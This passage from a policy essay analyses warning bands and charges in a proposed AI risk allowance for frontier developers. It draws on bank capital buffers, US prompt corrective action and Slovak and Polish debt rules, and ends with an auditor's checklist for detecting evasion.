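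Hiding a trigger has other drawbacks. It could weaken cooperation, as uncertainty about the threshold did in the climate experiments. Developers would find it harder to plan, and any that learned the trigger would have an advantage over the rest. The regulator could also move it without anyone noticing. These are good reasons to publish the trigger and make the steps small.

### Charging for rushed releases

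A regulator can make rushing unprofitable, even when the step is large, by charging a developer for submitting a rushed model, whether or not the developer gets to release it. Without the charge, in the game with two developers and ten points, a careful developer gets a payoff of 10 if its rival is also careful and nothing if its rival rushes. A developer that rushes gets 12 if its rival is careful and 6 if its rival also rushes.

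| Charge | Rushing against a careful rival | Rushing against a rushing rival | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | Rush |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | Be careful if the chance that the rival rushes is below 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | Be careful if that chance is below 3 in 4 |
| 7 | 5 | −1 | Be careful |

A charge above 2 makes care the best reply to a careful rival, but the charge must exceed 6 to make care the best choice whatever the rival does. With a charge c between 2 and 6, both developers may be careful or both may rush, depending on what each expects of the other. A developer then does best to be careful if the probability that its rival rushes is below (c − 2)/4. A moderate charge may therefore be enough only if the developers trust each other.

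The minimum charge depends heavily on the details. If developers pay only when they release a rushed model, the charge has to exceed 12, because when both rush, each has only an even chance of paying. With four developers, twenty points and the same payoffs of 10 and 12, a charge on submission has to exceed 8, which is how much a developer gains by rushing when two of its three rivals do. If the regulator catches only half of all rushed models, these minimum charges double.

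These fines are large compared with the 10 that a careful release is worth, and the regulator has to prove that a developer rushed. A developer with efficient tests might finish quickly without skipping anything, and a fine of most of a model's value would punish it for being good at testing. Another developer might hide its shortcuts. A very rich company might decide to pay the fine, which would give the government money but leave the public bearing the extra risk.

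Charging for rushed releases in points avoids some of these problems. When each developer has its own allowance, a rushed release uses 3 extra points. If a careful release uses 5 points and is worth 10, each point is worth 2, so the extra points amount to a charge of 6, the level at which rushing no longer benefits the developer, whatever its rival does. This holds only if the developer would have time to use those points before the period ends and assessors notice that the tests were short. Under a shared allowance, the regulator would have to impose the charge separately.

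## How warning bands fail in use and how to notice

Banks and governments have worked under stepped limits for decades, and several of those limits have stopped working. Some banks avoided the bands altogether, and others reached them too late for the restrictions to help. Governments have changed the rule or the way they count. An overseer of an AI risk allowance should expect similar problems, most of which leave signs that an outsider can look for.

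### When the band becomes the limit

In the financial crisis of 2007–09, many banks cut their lending but kept paying dividends. International regulators responded with the capital conservation buffer, part of the Basel III rules. A bank must hold shareholders' capital worth at least 4.5 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, and the buffer adds 2.5 percent, for a total of 7 percent. A bank that makes losses may let its capital fall into the buffer, but must then limit dividends and bonuses. When its capital is just below 7 percent, it must keep 40 percent of its profits, and that share rises in steps to 100 percent as its capital nears 4.5 percent.

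Regulators meant banks to use the buffer to keep lending in a crisis, and encouraged them to do so when the pandemic began in 2020. Most banks had plenty of capital above the buffer and didn't need it. Those closest to it seem to have lent less to stay out of it, according to *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022), an evaluation by the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the rules. It cites Berróspide and colleagues, who found that American banks with less room above the buffer held back lending to small and medium-sized businesses by 1.4 percentage points relative to other banks, and were 4.6 points more likely to end a lending relationship. In the euro area, Couaillier and colleagues found that the quarter of banks with the least room cut credit to companies by about 3.5 points relative to their peers.

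Other results are weaker. Duncan and colleagues found no significant relationship among American banks. The Committee's own analysis of 152 banks found that those with more room lent more, but the link lost statistical significance once the Committee allowed for other differences between banks. Governments were also supporting borrowers at the time, which makes the effect of the buffer hard to isolate. The finance magazine IFR reported that in 2021 the Committee said the framework "has not yet been clearly tested".

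The capital that banks aim for is probably better evidence. Couaillier studied 70 euro area banks and found that their capital targets respond no more strongly to the minimum than to the buffers above it, so banks seem to treat both as requirements. Of the 20 supervisory authorities that answered the Basel Committee's survey, only eight knew of any bank that had used its buffers since 2017. Those eight reported 26 banks, most of which had fallen into their buffers through losses or other mishaps rather than by choice. In another sample of 144 banks, about a tenth couldn't have used any of their buffers without breaching a separate limit on total borrowing.

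If AI developers reacted the same way, they would treat 70 points as the limit and leave the last 30 unused. Defenders of bands can answer that this would do less harm in AI than in banking, because a bank that avoids its buffer may deepen a recession by lending less, whereas leaving points unused means taking less risk. They can add that developers on a shared allowance would enter the band together, so none would look weaker than its rivals. But the public would still get fewer models than the agreed level of risk allowed, and developers would have as much reason to rush before 70 points as before a hard stop.

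When developers treat a warning band as the limit, the usual sign is bunching just short of it. At the end of 2005, many American banks held total capital just above 10 percent of their risk-weighted assets, the level below which regulators begin to restrict them. Bunching would be hard to see among only four developers, so an overseer should read their internal release plans instead. If every plan ends at 69 points, or developers just below a trigger hold back finished models for months, they are treating the band as the limit.

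An abrupt rule probably wouldn't make people less wary. Of 13 jurisdictions that answered the Committee's question, eight tighten limits on payouts gradually, while five ban them completely as soon as a bank enters the buffer. The Committee found no statistically significant difference in how markets reacted to banks nearing the buffer under the two kinds of rule. That test measured investors' reactions, not lending, and could have missed a moderate difference. A hard stop at 100 points would let developers use the whole allowance, but only because it restricts nothing before that point.

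### When the measure lags behind the danger

The 10 percent level comes from prompt corrective action, a stepped rule for weak banks. Congress introduced it in 1991 to make regulators deal with shortages of capital early and so limit losses to the fund that insures deposits, according to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*. Regulators apply several measures of capital, including this one:

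| Total capital | Category | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent or more | Well capitalised | None |
| 8 to 10 percent | Adequately capitalised | Limits on brokered deposits and high deposit rates |
| 6 to 8 percent | Undercapitalised | No dividends, limits on growth, and a plan to restore capital |
| Below 6 percent | Significantly undercapitalised | Limits on executives' pay, and an order to raise capital |

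The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the rule in 2011. It counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which had cost the insurance fund an estimated $60 billion. Every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for lack of capital caused the fund a loss. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through it.

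Capital is a late measure of trouble. Under the accounting rules of the time, banks recorded loan losses only after there was evidence that they had occurred, so a bank with many doubtful loans could still report capital above 10 percent. Loan growth gave an earlier warning. The Basel Committee compared 325 banks whose capital fell to between 8 and 10 percent during the crisis with 596 that came close but stayed above 10. The banks that fell below 10 percent had been expanding their loans faster before the crisis.

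The audit office's comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that the rule saved. The bunching above 10 percent suggests that some banks held more capital to avoid the restrictions. Many regulators regarded the rule as a backstop and often acted on other signs of weakness first. The losses are good evidence that capital triggers come too late for many failing banks, but not that the triggers achieve nothing.

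A running total of AI risk could lag in the same way. Suppose assessors assign each model 5 points at release, then take six months to learn that the right figure is 7. With one release a month, six models are always awaiting correction, so the running total is 12 points too low. When it reads 70, developers have used 82.

An overseer can detect first estimates that are too low by recording every revision. If the first estimates are fair, upward and downward revisions should be about equally common. If 11 of the last 12 revisions raised the charge, the first estimates are almost certainly too low, because chance alone would produce at least 11 upward revisions only about three times in a thousand.

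Defenders of bands would say the regulator should fix the measure and keep the bands. After the crisis, accounting bodies began requiring banks to set money aside for expected losses, before there is evidence that the losses have occurred. An AI regulator could likewise deduct 7 points from the allowance on the day of release and return 2 if later evidence is reassuring. Expected losses depend on forecasts, though, so this would reduce the delay but leave more room for argument.

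A hard stop would do worse here because it relies on the same late figure. When the recorded total reached 100, the true total would be 112. The bands in the running example slow developers near the limit to one release every four months, so only one or two models are awaiting correction and the true total is 102 to 104.

### When governments change the rule or the count

A Slovak constitutional law of 2011 sets five bands for public debt, and each band adds restrictions to those of the band below. In 2025 the top band began at 52 percent of GDP. Debt has been in that band since 2020 and reached 61.4 percent of GDP at the end of 2025, according to *Správa o hodnotení plnenia pravidiel rozpočtovej zodpovednosti a pravidiel rozpočtovej transparentnosti* (2026), a report by Slovakia's fiscal watchdog, the Council for Budget Responsibility. The Council checked the restrictions one by one.

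| What the law requires | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Propose measures to reduce the debt | Proposed none in 2025, and none in 2026 by the end of August |
| Freeze ministers' pay | Froze it, after raising ministers' expense allowances several times over |
| Block 3 percent of state spending | Blocked €708.5 million in 2023, all of it transfers between public bodies, which left the debt unchanged |
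| Propose a budget with no deficit | Got the 2026 budget, which had a deficit, through parliament a month before an exemption ended |
| Ask parliament for a vote of confidence | Asked almost seven months late |

The exemption spares each new government from the three strictest bands for 24 months. Lopatka and Hovet (2026) report in *Slovak government wins confidence vote after debt breach* that such exemptions let successive governments avoid the toughest measures as debt climbed. The latest exemption ended in November 2025. The government asked for the confidence vote only on June 17, 2026, the day the Constitutional Court ruled that it had to, and won it the next day with 78 of 150 votes.

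The Council for Budget Responsibility says the prime minister had already claimed another exemption, which lasts 36 months, in May. He insisted on it in July, arguing that spending under international treaties exceeded 3 percent of GDP, according to Teraz.sk's *Premiér* (2026). The Council had seen no evidence that the conditions for it had been met. In October the Council found that the draft budget for 2027 also broke the law, Teraz.sk's *RRZ* (2026) reports. The president signed the budget at the end of that month, with a planned deficit of 4.94 percent of GDP, up from an expected 4.37 percent in 2026, according to Rádio RSI English's *President Signs Next Year's State Budget into Law* (2026).

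The finance ministry disputes some of the Council's readings of the law, including on whether local budgets passed before the exemption ended had to comply. The pandemic and high energy prices also worsened Slovakia's finances, so evasion doesn't explain all of the debt. But the dates and amounts leave little doubt that governments planned around the bands.

Poland changed both its debt rule and the amount of debt counted under it. Its constitution limits public debt to 60 percent of GDP, and its finance law adds lower triggers. In 2013, when debt was above the first trigger of 50 percent, parliament suspended the restrictions tied to that trigger and later repealed them. In 2014 the state took over and cancelled government bonds that belonged to private pension funds. This cut recorded debt by roughly 8 percent of GDP, but the state also took on the duty to pay the pensions.

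The remaining lower trigger is 55 percent, and crossing it would freeze public-sector wages and limit increases in social benefits. At the end of March 2026, Polish debt was 61.6 percent of GDP by the European Union's method (Euronews, 2026), which is over Poland's constitutional limit. By Poland's own method it was only 50.6 percent, because that method leaves out the debt of some state-managed funds (Notes from Poland, 2026). That is more than 4 points below the 55 percent trigger.

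Even a breach under the Polish method wouldn't bring quick restraint. The state-controlled bank PKO BP expects a breach by 2027 at the latest but drastic cuts only in 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Poland's 7% deficit unlikely to trigger debt crisis but raises bond-market risk*. The finance ministry has also underestimated deficits, which exceeded its first projections by 1.3 percentage points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025, according to XYZ's *Government postpones tougher belt-tightening. The problem will return after the election*.

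A government could likewise leave out of an AI allowance the models that companies use only internally, or those built for the military. If those models account for a fifth of the risk, the running total will show 80 points when developers have used all 100. A company can also drop its own rule before it applies, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. To notice such changes, an overseer should keep a second count that always uses the first day's definitions. A growing gap between the two counts is a clear warning, and so is a burst of decisions just before an exemption ends.

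Poland's experience suggests that a single limit may be easier to protect than several. Its 60 percent limit is in the constitution and has survived, while parliament removed the 50 percent trigger by ordinary law. However, the constitution leaves the method of counting to ordinary law, so governments have been able to keep the limit while narrowing what it covers. A regulator that wants bands should give the triggers and definitions the same legal protection as the limit itself. Slovakia comes closer to this, since changing its debt law takes at least 90 votes in parliament, according to European Newsroom.

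Supporters of bands can point out that Slovakia's strictest requirement is itself abrupt. A government in the top band has to propose a budget with no deficit for the following year, however large the current deficit. One government proposed a balanced budget for 2024–2026 but said that carrying it out would cause a recession, according to the Council for Budget Responsibility's *Report on Compliance with the Fiscal Responsibility and Fiscal Transparency Rules* (2025). The Council therefore suggested stricter measures in the lower bands and some protection from sudden changes at the top.

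More gradual steps wouldn't have been enough, because the government also ignored the mild duty to propose measures. But it acted on the day the court ruled. An AI law should therefore set a deadline for each restriction and let someone other than the regulator sue to enforce it.

### When developers estimate their own risk

In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. The bank switched to a new model that cut the estimate roughly in half, which brought the unit back within its limit without making its positions any safer. Its traders kept adding to those positions, which eventually lost more than $6 billion, a US Senate investigation found in 2013.

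AI developers would have the same temptation. In the running example, each point is worth 2 units to a developer. Suppose persuading an assessor to take one point off the charge costs 0.5 units in experts' time, while safeguards that remove a point of real risk cost 3 units. The developer gains 1.5 units by arguing but loses 1 by making the model safer. If assessors record every careful release as 4 points when it really uses 5, developers can make 25 releases before the stop, and the true total is 125 points.

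A developer can lower its risk estimate without lying. It can test a model with less effort, assume that its safeguards will hold, or choose a flattering baseline, such as human performance, which Ziosi and colleagues found some companies using. Auditors also have few stated standards to hold developers to. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed expressed its risk tolerance as a probability times a severity or documented how it had set that tolerance.

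Outside checks don't yet fill this gap. They are still mostly narrow technical evaluations of what models can do and how well safeguards work, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). An evaluator may confirm that a model can help with a cyberattack without seeing how the company turned that result into a probability of catastrophe, the step that determines how much is deducted from the allowance.

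The floor that Mehta borrows from banking and outside auditors who check the inputs would limit the damage but not prevent it. If the floor were 72.5 percent of the standard charge and every developer argued its charge down to that level, developers would take about 138 points of risk for every 100 recorded.

In the running example, developers make only two careful releases between 60 and 70 points, too few to show whether they lower their charges as the total approaches a trigger. A better way to detect manipulation is to give the raw test results to a second team that doesn't know the running total or the developer's estimate. If the developer's charges average 4 points and the second team's average 5 for the same models, the regulator has found the problem without waiting for a catastrophe. Any change of method that lowers the total should also go to the second team for review before it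 takes effect.

A hard stop wouldn't remove the temptation to argue estimates down, because every point a developer argues away makes room for a fifth of another release, with or without bands. Bands add three more triggers at which a small change in the estimate matters, but they also stretch the last 30 points from six months to 22, which leaves more time to find mistakes if someone is rechecking the estimates.

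### A checklist for auditing the bands

The auditor should report to the legislature, not the regulator, because several of these questions concern the regulator's own conduct. Each question needs an answer at least once a year, and again whenever the total enters a new band.

- **Use:** Do developers' internal plans continue past the next trigger, or do they all stop just short of it?
- **Delay:** How long did each restriction take to start after the total crossed its trigger, and was that longer than the regulator assumed when it placed the band?
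- **Effect:** Did developers use fewer points per month once the band began? If not, they may be complying only on paper, as Slovakia did when it blocked spending that had no effect on its debt.
- **Revisions:** How many corrections raised a model's charge, how many lowered it, and how long did they take?
- **Definitions:** What would the total be under the definitions in force on the first day?
- **Exemptions:** Who received one, how many points did it cover, and what did they do in the last weeks before it ended?
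- **Estimates:** How far do developers' figures differ from those of a second team that scored the same models without seeing them?
- **Enforcement:** Which of last year's problems remain, and who can take the regulator or a developer to court over them?
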